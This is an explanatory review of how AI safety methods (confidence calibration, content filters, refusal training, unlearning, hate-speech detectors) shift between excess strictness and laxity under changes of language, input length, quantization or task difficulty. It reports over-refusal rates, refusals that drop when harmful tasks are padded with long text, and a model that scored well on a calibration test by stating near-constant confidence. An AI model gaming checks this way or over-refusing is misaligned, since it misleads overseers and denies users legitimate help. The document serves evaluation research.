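# Safety methods that err in opposite directions under different deployment conditions

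## What it means for a safety method to change its failure direction

A language model can estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the guess was within a given margin of the truth. With a margin of one year, the models were far too confident: their average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. On the easier version, with a margin of twenty years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

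A safety method is any technique meant to keep an AI system from doing harm or misleading its users. Stated confidence is one, since readers can use it to decide which answers to check. Others include filters in front of models, training models to refuse dangerous requests, deleting particular facts from them, and safety instructions for groups of models that work together. All of these can fail by being too strict or too lax, and a method's failure direction is whichever of the two it mainly does. Developers measure that direction in a test. A deployment condition is any feature of use that can differ from the test, such as the language, input length, numerical precision, question difficulty or available tools. Evidence on how such conditions affect the failure direction comes from studies of stated confidence, hate-speech detection in eleven languages, filters on image prompts, refusal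 by agents with long inputs, unlearning, and safety instructions in groups of agents.

### Too strict and too lax

A filter, or a model trained to refuse, is too strict when it blocks something harmless and too lax when it lets something harmful through. Excess strictness in a chatbot is usually called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", where the user wants to stop a program but the wording resembles a request for help with violence. For content moderation, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) use the terms over-flagging and under-protection in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a method blocks, flags or refuses, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through.

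Whether a method errs "mainly" in one direction depends on its error rates, each measured as a share of its own group of cases. Suppose a filter has a false-positive rate and a miss rate of 16% each, and screens 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful. It blocks 1,584 harmless messages and lets 16 harmful ones through. These counts make the filter look far too strict, but they mostly reflect how rare harmful messages are in the traffic. The rates also depend on which cases the tester chooses. Almost any filter will seem stricter when tested on harmless messages picked for their resemblance to abuse than on everyday messages.

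Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a model that has already learned it, for instance to protect someone's privacy. The forget set is the material the method should remove, and the retain set is the material it should leave intact. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, call the two failures under-forgetting and over-forgetting, and one of their test topics, the Challenger space shuttle disaster, can illustrate both. Under-forgetting, the lax error, occurs if a model no longer answers when asked how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart but still gives the figure when the question mentions only "the disaster of January 1986". Over-forgetting, the strict error, occurs if the model can no longer work out which letter is the first to occur twice in the word "Challenger".

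A single unlearned model can both keep facts it was meant to forget and lose knowledge it was meant to keep. The GradDiff method pushes up a model's error on the forget set while training it to keep its answers on the retain set. After Peleg and colleagues applied it to a small Llama model with an earlier set of training questions, the model revealed none of the target facts when asked directly, but revealed 16% of them in response to at least one form of question. Its accuracy on unrelated questions that shared words with the topic dropped from 70% to 42%. Leftover knowledge is easier to measure than lost knowledge, because a tester can list the facts in the forget set and rephrase the questions about them. The retain set is everything else the model knows, so a good score there covers only the areas someone thought to test.

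Quantization is the deployment condition that matters most for unlearning so far. It stores a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models unlearned with some protection for their other abilities retained 21% at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization, of the knowledge they were meant to forget.

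Errors in a model's stated confidence matter only when a reader or program acts on it. Underconfidence counts as too strict because it can lead them to discard right answers, and overconfidence counts as too lax because it can lead them to accept wrong ones. The signed calibration gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. In the age-guessing task, the gap was +24.6 percentage points at the one-year margin and −11.5 at the twenty-year margin. Expected calibration error, a more common measure, averages the absolute size of such gaps, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

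### Three patterns

The word "reversal" can refer to quite different findings, and they need different evidence.

A safety method changes its failure direction when it is mainly too strict in one condition and mainly too lax in another. For example, Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier that flagged 57.8% of harmless cases and missed 24.6% of hateful ones in Portuguese. In French, it flagged 41.9% of harmless cases and missed 54.3% of hateful ones.

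A safety method reverses its effect when it reduces a harm in one condition and increases it in another, compared with not using the method. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) simulated groups of ten agents (models that act over many steps). It found that giving a safety instruction to more of the agents lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English and raised it in Japanese, though the rise in Japanese was specific to one model.

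Two systems shift in opposite directions when the same change of condition makes one stricter and the other laxer. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less.

None of these implies the others. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano still failed to refuse most of the harmful tasks, so it had become stricter without becoming too strict. A rise in refusals of harmful requests is a shift, but by itself it shows only that the miss rate fell. Showing over-refusal requires testing the system on harmless requests and counting how many it refuses.

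The research literature does not always keep to this. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators on matched pairs of prompts that differed only in their dialect of English. They say that one filter, LatentGuard, over-flags toxic prompts in African American English, because it caught 52.4% of them, compared with 37.3% in Standard American English. But the filter is meant to catch toxic prompts, so catching more of them is not a sign of excess strictness. Flagging more harmless prompts is, and that share rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, an increase of 4.3 percentage points compared with 15.1 for toxic prompts.

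### Threshold and separation

When both error rates move, the cause may be a change in the filter's operating point or a change in its separation. Most filters compute a score for each case and block the case if the score passes a threshold. The operating point is the threshold at which an operator runs the system. Separation is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

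Suppose a filter's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 2 for harmful ones. The filter blocks any case that scores above 1, halfway between the two means. It therefore blocks the 15.9% of harmless cases that score more than one standard deviation above their mean, and lets through the 15.9% of harmful cases that score more than one standard deviation below theirs.

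If a new setting, such as another language, raises every score by 1 and the threshold stays the same, the average harmless case scores exactly at the threshold. The filter then blocks half of the harmless cases and misses only 2.3% of the harmful ones. If the setting lowers every score by 1 instead, the filter blocks only 2.3% of the harmless cases and misses half of the harmful ones.

| Setting | Mean score, harmless | Mean score, harmful | False-positive rate | Miss rate | AUC |
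|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.92 |
| Every score up by 1 | 1 | 3 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.92 |
| Every score down by 1 | −1 | 1 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Groups closer together | 0.5 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.76 |

The filter is mainly too strict in the raised setting and mainly too lax in the lowered one, a reversal that an average over the three settings hides. Its separation is the same in every setting, so an operator who knew which setting applied could restore the original error rates by moving the threshold to 2 for the raised setting or to 0 for the lowered one.

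The last row of the table shows a different problem, in which the two groups of scores have moved towards each other and both errors have nearly doubled. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. At a threshold of 1.5, the false-positive rate is back to 15.9%, but the filter misses half of the harmful cases. Something similar happened to PolyGuard, a multilingual moderation model, in tests by Sabadin and colleagues. From English to Arabic, its false-positive rate rose from 60.7% to 69.0%, its miss rate rose from 0.7% to 15.9%, and its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59. Arabic speakers who labelled the same cases told them apart well, so the cases were not too ambiguous to classify.

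Published error rates are often enough to tell a moved threshold from lost separation, at least roughly. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint stimuli, supplies the formulas. Write *H* for the share of harmful cases that the system catches, *F* for its false-positive rate, and *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

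*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *d′* is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, and *c*, the criterion, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. A stricter system has a lower *c*. In the first three rows of the table, *d′* stays at 2 while *c* goes from 0 to −1 to +1. If both curves are normal with equal spread, the AUC is Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Real scores may not have that shape, and a single pair of error rates is not enough to tell whether they do.

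*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies these formulas to refusals by 13 language models. It keeps the users' requests fixed and varies the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 under prompts that put direct answers first, and it was lower under the refusal-first prompts in all 13 models. The effect on *d′* was smaller and less consistent, with averages of 2.46 under the direct-answer prompts and 2.25 under prompts that asked for evidence. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, lowering the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to about 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to about 7%. A developer who counted only the unsafe requests would see an improvement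 in safety, even though the model had mostly just become more likely to refuse. The evidence is stronger for the ten open models than for the three frontier models, which gave only 28 to 30 responses each under a given prompt.

Whether such a shift helps depends on where the system started. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two models on a test of when to call an external tool. The models' balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on cases that call for the tool and on cases that do not) were 0.65 and 0.64. One model seldom called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. In further experiments, Dong and colleagues made models more likely to act without significantly changing how well they distinguished cases that called for action from cases that did not. Accuracy rose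 in models that had acted too rarely and fell in models that had acted too often. So a method that always shifts the threshold in the same way can help one system and hurt another.

Models seem to differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as in their threshold for refusing. If they differed only in threshold, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found practically no correlation between the two rates across 21 models (*r* = −0.03). Several of those models almost never complied with harmful requests, which leaves less variation to correlate, but the over-refusal rates ranged from 0.3% to 40.7%.

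Both kinds of change can occur in the same filter. Kim and colleagues also tested NSFW-T, a text classifier for image prompts, which caught 71.6% of toxic prompts in Standard American English and flagged 15.6% of harmless ones. The figures were 88.1% and 32.4% in African American English, and 76.1% and 43.8% in Chicano English, so the filter was stricter in both dialects. The formula gives a *d′* of about 1.6 for Standard American English, 1.6 for African American English and 0.9 for Chicano English. Assuming normal curves of equal spread, raising the threshold in each dialect until the false-positive rate returned to 15.6% would leave the filter catching about 73% of toxic prompts in African American English, slightly more than in Standard American English, and about 44% in Chicano English.

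## Stated confidence: too low on easy tasks, too high on hard ones

The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence in an answer is to ask the model. For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues told each model to reason briefly, pick an answer, and give every option a probability between 0 and 1. They rescaled any set of probabilities that did not add up to 1, then took the chosen option's probability as the model's confidence. Researchers can also use the model's next-token probabilities, or sample many answers to one question and count how many agree. But companies often hide token probabilities, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost, so asking is usually the practical choice for a deployed product.

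An operator can use the system's stated confidence to decide whether it answers, abstains or hands the question to a person. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as having a person check an answer, checking is cheaper on average whenever the chance of an error is above one in ten. The system should then hand over every answer with a stated confidence below 90%.

This rule would have failed in both directions for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that Michael and colleagues tested. On reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, the model got 98.8% right with an average confidence of 82.6%, so the rule would have sent a typical answer to a person unnecessarily. In another test, the model rated ready-made answers, of which only 52.1% were true. Its average confidence in them was 95.7%, so the rule would have let a typical answer through unchecked.

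Some systems let the model decide whether to answer. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult tasks in *Beyond Confidence*. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, 32.2% of the answers it gave were right, and this rose to 35.2% when the prompt told it to consider its confidence first. Gemini 3 Flash barely changed, going from 52.4% to 52.8%.

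### Measures with and without a sign

For *n* answers, let *pᵢ* be the stated confidence in answer *i*, and let *cᵢ* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The signed calibration gap is

gap = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *cᵢ*).

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

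ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*n*) · |conf(*m*) − acc(*m*)|,

where *nₘ* is the number of answers in bin *m*. The absolute value makes opposite errors look alike. On true-or-false trivia, DeepSeek-V3 had an average confidence of 92.9% and an accuracy of 82.9%. On science questions its confidence was 86.6% and its accuracy 97.1%. The gaps are about +10 and −10.5 percentage points, but Michael and colleagues' ECE figures for the two tests are 0.10 and 0.11.

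The signed gap has a weakness of its own, because overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, deal with this by splitting the calibration error into two parts. Write *a*(*p*) for the true share of right answers among those with stated confidence *p*, and (*x*)₊ for *x* when it is positive and 0 otherwise. For confidence in a chosen answer, the two parts are

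overconfident part = average of (*p* − *a*(*p*))₊

underconfident part = average of (*a*(*p*) − *p*)₊.

The overconfident and underconfident parts add up to the calibration error (ECE), and the first minus the second is the signed gap. Readers can therefore estimate the two parts from the published figures as (ECE + gap)/2 and (ECE − gap)/2. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B on the SAT questions, the gap was only +1.7 points but the ECE was 0.12. This implies an overconfident part of about 0.07 and an underconfident part of about 0.05, although with only 173 questions, some of each is due to chance.

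The binned ECE counts random variation within each bin as error, so even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero. V-ECE uses no bins. Berta and colleagues use part of the data to fit a curve that predicts accuracy from confidence. For each held-out answer, they add *p* − *c* to the overconfident part if the curve lies below the stated confidence, or *c* − *p* to the underconfident part if it lies above. They then divide both totals by the number of answers.

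The curve only has to fall on the correct side of the stated confidence. Falling on the wrong side lowers the estimate on average, so the method tends to report too little error. In a simulation with equal amounts of overconfidence and underconfidence, it split the error evenly between the two. The rest of the testing used classifiers for tabular data, so it is not yet known how well the method works on confidence stated by language models.

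### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis beforehand. Across eleven models and six question sets, the models were overconfident on average, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. But on the two easiest sets, the science questions (SciQ) and the SAT reading questions (SAT-EN), ten of the eleven were underconfident. On LSAT-AR, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, accuracy averaged 58.6% and confidence about 84%. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

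The results for two of the models show that a test is hard or easy only relative to the model taking it.

| Question set | Claude Sonnet 4: accuracy | Confidence | Gap | GPT-o3: accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN (reading) | 98.8% | 82.6% | −16.2 | 97.7% | 75.6% | −22.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 96.9% | 91.7% | −5.2 | 98.1% | 82.7% | −15.4 |
| BoolQ (trivia) | 84.3% | 92.0% | +7.7 | 86.1% | 82.6% | −3.5 |
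| LSAT-AR (logic) | 45.3% | 71.4% | +26.1 | 96.5% | 81.5% | −15.0 |

The logic puzzles were easy for GPT-o3, which was underconfident on all four sets. Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident on reading and science but overconfident on logic, so an operator who had checked it only on reading and science would have expected it to be too cautious. The logic result is based on just 86 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those to which every model gave a usable response.

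These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, and the comparison between them was not part of the original plan. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, the age-guessing task, in which difficulty can vary while everything else stays the same. The prompt gives a person's sex, an age that the person has already reached, and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For a guess *k* and a margin *r*, the true probability is

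*P* = Σ *Sᵢ* · *qᵢ*, summed over ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*.

Here *Sᵢ* is the chance that someone of that sex and age lives to age *i*, and *qᵢ* is the chance of dying at that age. Both come from US Social Security Administration life tables. Difficulty is 1 minus the highest *P* that any guess can achieve. It is hard to guess anyone's age at death to within one year, but easy to guess it to within twenty years for a man who has already reached 80.

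Discounting the models' stated confidence at every margin would reduce their 24.6-point overconfidence at the one-year margin but worsen their 11.5-point underconfidence at the twenty-year margin.

Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A model that guessed as well as possible but always stated the same confidence would have a slope of 1, and a model whose confidence fully tracked difficulty would have a slope of 0. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The six chat models averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17.

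Some of the reasoning models may have done better because they had memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the responses for signs of memorisation, and found strong evidence in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the flattest slopes. Still, Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and had a slope of only 0.18. The hard-easy effect also persisted in the responses with no evidence of memorisation.

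The newest of these eleven models date from 2025. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested more recent ones on 38 tasks, divided into standard and hard, and had each model rate its confidence from 1 to 10 after answering. Confidence was too high in almost every case. On standard tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as models got larger. On hard tasks, even for large models, an estimate based on how much effort they reported was much closer to their accuracy than their stated confidence was. Newer models are therefore still overconfident on hard tasks, but these results show little sign of underconfidence on easier ones.

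### Confidence that barely moves

The cause is easier to see in a recommender system, because the same task can have very different success rates in different catalogs. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four models the 30 most recent items from a user's history. Each model recommended ten more and rated its confidence in them from 0 to 100. A recommendation counted as right if the item existed in the catalog, which was a set of films (MovieLens), local businesses (Yelp) or toys (Amazon).

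Across the twelve combinations of model and catalog, average confidence ranged from 67 to 86, while accuracy ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were underconfident on films, where they almost never invented a title, and overconfident on toys, where about half of the titles did not exist. On Yelp, three were underconfident and one was overconfident. Allowing for errors in matching titles to the catalog changes at most one of these seven underconfident and five overconfident results. Ravikumar subtracts confidence from accuracy; reversing the sign to match the definition above gives gaps of +24.4 to +42.7 points for toys.

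Confidence varied about three times as much between models as between catalogs (a variance of 19.2 against 6.0). Each model seems to have a usual level of confidence, so it is underconfident on catalogs where its accuracy is above that level and overconfident where its accuracy is below it. Mistral Large's confidence also barely changed within the toy catalog, although its accuracy was 28.2% for users whose next purchase was an unpopular item and 52.1% for the others.

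Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why a fixed correction cannot work. Its confidence on toys follows from its average of 72.9% over the three catalogs.

| Catalog | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap | Gap after subtracting 24.4 | Gap after adding 21.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 98.8% | 77.8% | −21.0 | −45.4 | 0.0 |
| Yelp | 85.6% | 67.2% | −18.4 | −42.8 | +2.6 |
| Amazon Toys | 49.4% | 73.8% | +24.4 | 0.0 | +45.4 |

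Subtracting 24.4 points from stated confidence corrects the average for toys but more than doubles the error for films and businesses. Adding 21 points roughly corrects the averages for films and businesses but nearly doubles the error for toys. The three original gaps average −5 points, which would look like mild underconfidence.

Michael and colleagues explain such patterns as regression to the mean. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through a noisy signal, so confidence moves less. If confidence rises by *b* points for every point of accuracy, and the two are equal at an accuracy of *A*\*, then at any accuracy *A*

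gap = (1 − *b*)(*A*\* − *A*).

From the hardest level of LifeEval to the easiest, accuracy rose by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3, so *b* is about 0.56. A straight line between the two levels puts *A*\* at about 66%, with overconfidence below that accuracy and underconfidence above it. In the recommender study, *b* is close to 0, and *A*\* is the model's usual stated confidence.

If this explanation is right, part of the effect may not come from misreported confidence. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones right, cannot distinguish the two, and always states 75% confidence. If half of the questions are easy, its ECE is zero, and 75% is the best estimate it can give. But it is still 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones, so an operator whose users ask only hard questions gets an overconfident system.

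Missing information cannot fully explain this pattern, though. In LifeEval, the prompt states the margin, so a model has the information it needs to tell a hard question from an easy one. In the recommender study, the models could not see the catalog, but Ravikumar also thinks they were rating how good a recommendation was rather than how likely the item was to exist.

Two studies give some idea of where the insensitivity comes from. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and found that they recognised the hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks barely tracked their success. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of models' excess confidence to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably,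 though stronger adjustments began to disrupt other useful processing.

The reversal can also appear when the model isn't asked to state its confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on competition maths. On school maths, the underconfident models' most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples gave other answers, which lowered its share.

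### Recalibration when the task changes

Developers usually correct miscalibrated probabilities with temperature scaling. A model computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number *τ* before this conversion. The developer chooses the *τ* that gives the best fit on a set of labelled examples. A *τ* above 1 spreads the probabilities out and lowers confidence, and a *τ* below 1 does the opposite. A single *τ* cannot lower a model's confidence on toys and raise it on films, so temperature scaling has the same problem as a fixed subtraction.

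Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured how much the choice of examples matters. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions, first with a temperature fitted to the same kind of questions and then with fitting data from elsewhere. The last column of the table shows results for CALM, their own training method, in the second setting.

| Model | ECE, no correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from other data | CALM trained on other data |
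|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling worked well on familiar questions. When the temperature was fitted on other data, it left two models worse calibrated than they were with no correction and gave Mistral only a small part of the possible benefit. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether the two failures came from lowering confidence too much or too little.

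Even a perfect correction to a model's stated confidence can stop working when only the model's success rate changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the link between confidence and success depends on the base rate. Suppose a model is right half of the time, and its answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a stated 80% then multiplies the odds of being right by four. Now suppose the success rate changes, but the model's confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers as well as before. On questions where the model is right only 20% of the time, the starting odds are 1 to 4, so an answer at 80% is right half of the time. On questions where it is right 80% of the time, an answer at 80% is right about 94% of the time.

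The obvious remedy is to recalibrate in the new setting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, cites a result that as few as 50 labelled examples are enough to recover most of the lost calibration. This works because a model often still ranks its more reliable answers above its less reliable ones after a change of task, even when its confidence is too high or too low overall.

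In the recommender study, the confidence ranking itself was poor. Ravikumar set confidence thresholds using a separate group of users and discarded recommendations below them. Across 48 combinations of model, catalog and threshold, this filtering reduced the share of invented items by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 combinations the share rose. Recalibration could bring Claude's average confidence on toys down to 49%, but it would not show which half of the recommendations to drop.

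Changing the prompt did not fix calibration either. Ravikumar tested a prompt that tied the task to the catalog on two models with the Yelp data. Claude's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 91.1%, but its confidence fell from 67.2% to 53.0%. The gap between them widened from −18.4 to −38.1 points, and Claude's ECE rose to 0.380. Llama-3.3's confidence rose from 75.4% to 85.6%, but its accuracy rose about as much, from 87.1% to 98.5%, so it remained about 12 points underconfident. Ravikumar still recommends such prompts, which did reduce the number of invented businesses.

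### Training methods that carry over

If a correction fitted after training depends on the task, a developer can instead try to train the model to be better calibrated. CALM does this by rewarding less concentrated probabilities while requiring the model to keep fitting its training examples. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it reduced the ECE of all four models on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, while Vicuna's rose slightly. When they trained on one set of open-ended questions and tested on another, the average error fell from 0.085 to 0.067. CALM assumes that overconfidence is the main problem, and its reward favours lower confidence, which is the wrong change for questions like those from SciQ or the SAT, where most models are already underconfident.

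Another approach is to train a model with a reward that penalizes both underconfidence and overconfidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The model attempts each training problem several times. The reward compares the first figure with the share of attempts that succeed, and the second with whether that particular answer is right. Both penalties are the squared difference, so a figure that is too low receives the same penalty as one that is too high by the same amount.

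Finlay and colleagues trained only on maths problems, then tested the final confidence on other subjects. For the smaller of two models, with 7 billion parameters, this training reduced the ECE from 0.419 to 0.093 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.276 to 0.082 on trivia. A version with the two rewards swapped did slightly better on maths (0.024 compared with 0.028) but worse on every other subject, so a developer who tested only on maths would have picked the wrong version.

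The same experiments show that a model can pass a calibration test by stating nearly the same confidence every time. With one of the rival methods, in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning, the larger model had an ECE of 0.023 on maths, almost the best result. But its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.508, close to chance. The model was right 83% of the time and had apparently learned to state a confidence near that for every problem. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it answered only 5% correctly and its ECE was 0.756.

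Other recent methods also report good results on new tasks, with some exceptions:

- *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to judge the answers. After learning from maths it remained well calibrated on factual questions, and its lead over rival methods grew. It became less reliable when further training had changed how the answering model reasons.
- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) predicts how often a model's repeated answers would agree. When the language changed, it had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A simpler variant did well on familiar data but was worse than the raw probabilities when the maths problems came from a different set.
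- *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports good calibration after training on easy science questions and testing on harder ones, but all of its language-model tests use multiple-choice questions.

Confidence is still not safe to use on questions far harder than those in training. On SimpleQA, CALIBER reduced the smaller model's ECE from 0.720 to 0.296, but the larger model still had an ECE of 0.399 with an accuracy of 4.9%. At least 0.35 of that 0.399 must be overconfidence, because confidence cannot fall below zero and so the underconfident part of the ECE cannot exceed the accuracy.

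## Hate-speech detectors in eleven languages: silencing some speakers, leaving others unprotected

Social media platforms use hate-speech detectors to decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human moderator. A detector can be too strict and silence people who have done nothing wrong, or too lax and fail to protect the people whom hate speech targets. Early research mostly studied detectors that were too strict with speakers of African American English.

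Sabadin and colleagues trace this research to 2019, when Maarten Sap and colleagues studied widely used training data and found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels. Models trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Part of the bias came from the labelling, because annotators called fewer tweets offensive when told the likely dialect. The same year, Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a similar bias in all of them.

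In a 2022 study by Sap and others, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. This suggests that a detector trained on their labels would tend to make both errors, flagging Black speakers and missing abuse of Black people.

The dialect gap persists. Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of Standard American English. But research on this gap compares dialects of a single language, and most of it measures only one of the two errors. Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors in eleven languages.

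### Harmless look-alikes and hate without slurs

The English test cases come from *HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). The researchers interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research, and wrote 3,728 short statements that are clearly hateful or clearly harmless. They made most of the statements by filling in templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]" with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants.

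The harmless statements closely resemble hateful ones. Some mention a group positively ("I love immigrants"), some negate a hateful statement, and some are counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hate in order to object to it. A few contain reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The hateful statements include implicit derogation, which contains no slur, profanity or explicit insult, as in the template "[group] belong in a zoo".

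*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages. Native speakers adapted the English cases rather than translating them literally. The new tests leave out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages. The Arabic cases are in Egyptian Arabic, and the Hindi cases are in Latin letters, as many people write Hindi online.

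For each language, Sabadin and colleagues used 882 to 973 harmless cases that resemble hate speech and 138 to 145 cases of implicit hate. They left out insults aimed at people such as politicians, which the test suites label as non-hateful but a platform might reasonably block. They measured false-positive rates on the harmless look-alikes rather than on everyday posts, and their miss rates do not cover slurs or threats.

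In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmless cases the system flagged, and the second is the percentage of implicit hate it missed.

| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Small guard model | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 55.7 / 29.3 | 48.9 / 19.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
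| Italian | 32.5 / 75.0 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 49.0 / 24.3 | 59.1 / 1.4 |
| Dutch | 30.8 / 67.1 | 39.1 / 37.1 | 45.7 / 25.7 | 58.9 / 2.1 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 / 75.4 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
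| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 0.0 / 100.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

### The word list

The simplest system flags any case that contains a word from HurtLex, a list of offensive words in more than fifty languages. HurtLex is a semi-automatic translation of an Italian source, so it covers some languages much better than others. The system flagged 52.7% of the harmless cases in English but only 4.3% in Arabic, where it also missed all the implicit hate.

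The word list caught some implicit hate, even though implicit hate contains no slurs, mostly because the list includes words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black". Those words also occur in the harmless cases. In English, the list flagged a smaller share of the hateful cases (39.3%) than of the harmless ones, so it did worse than chance.

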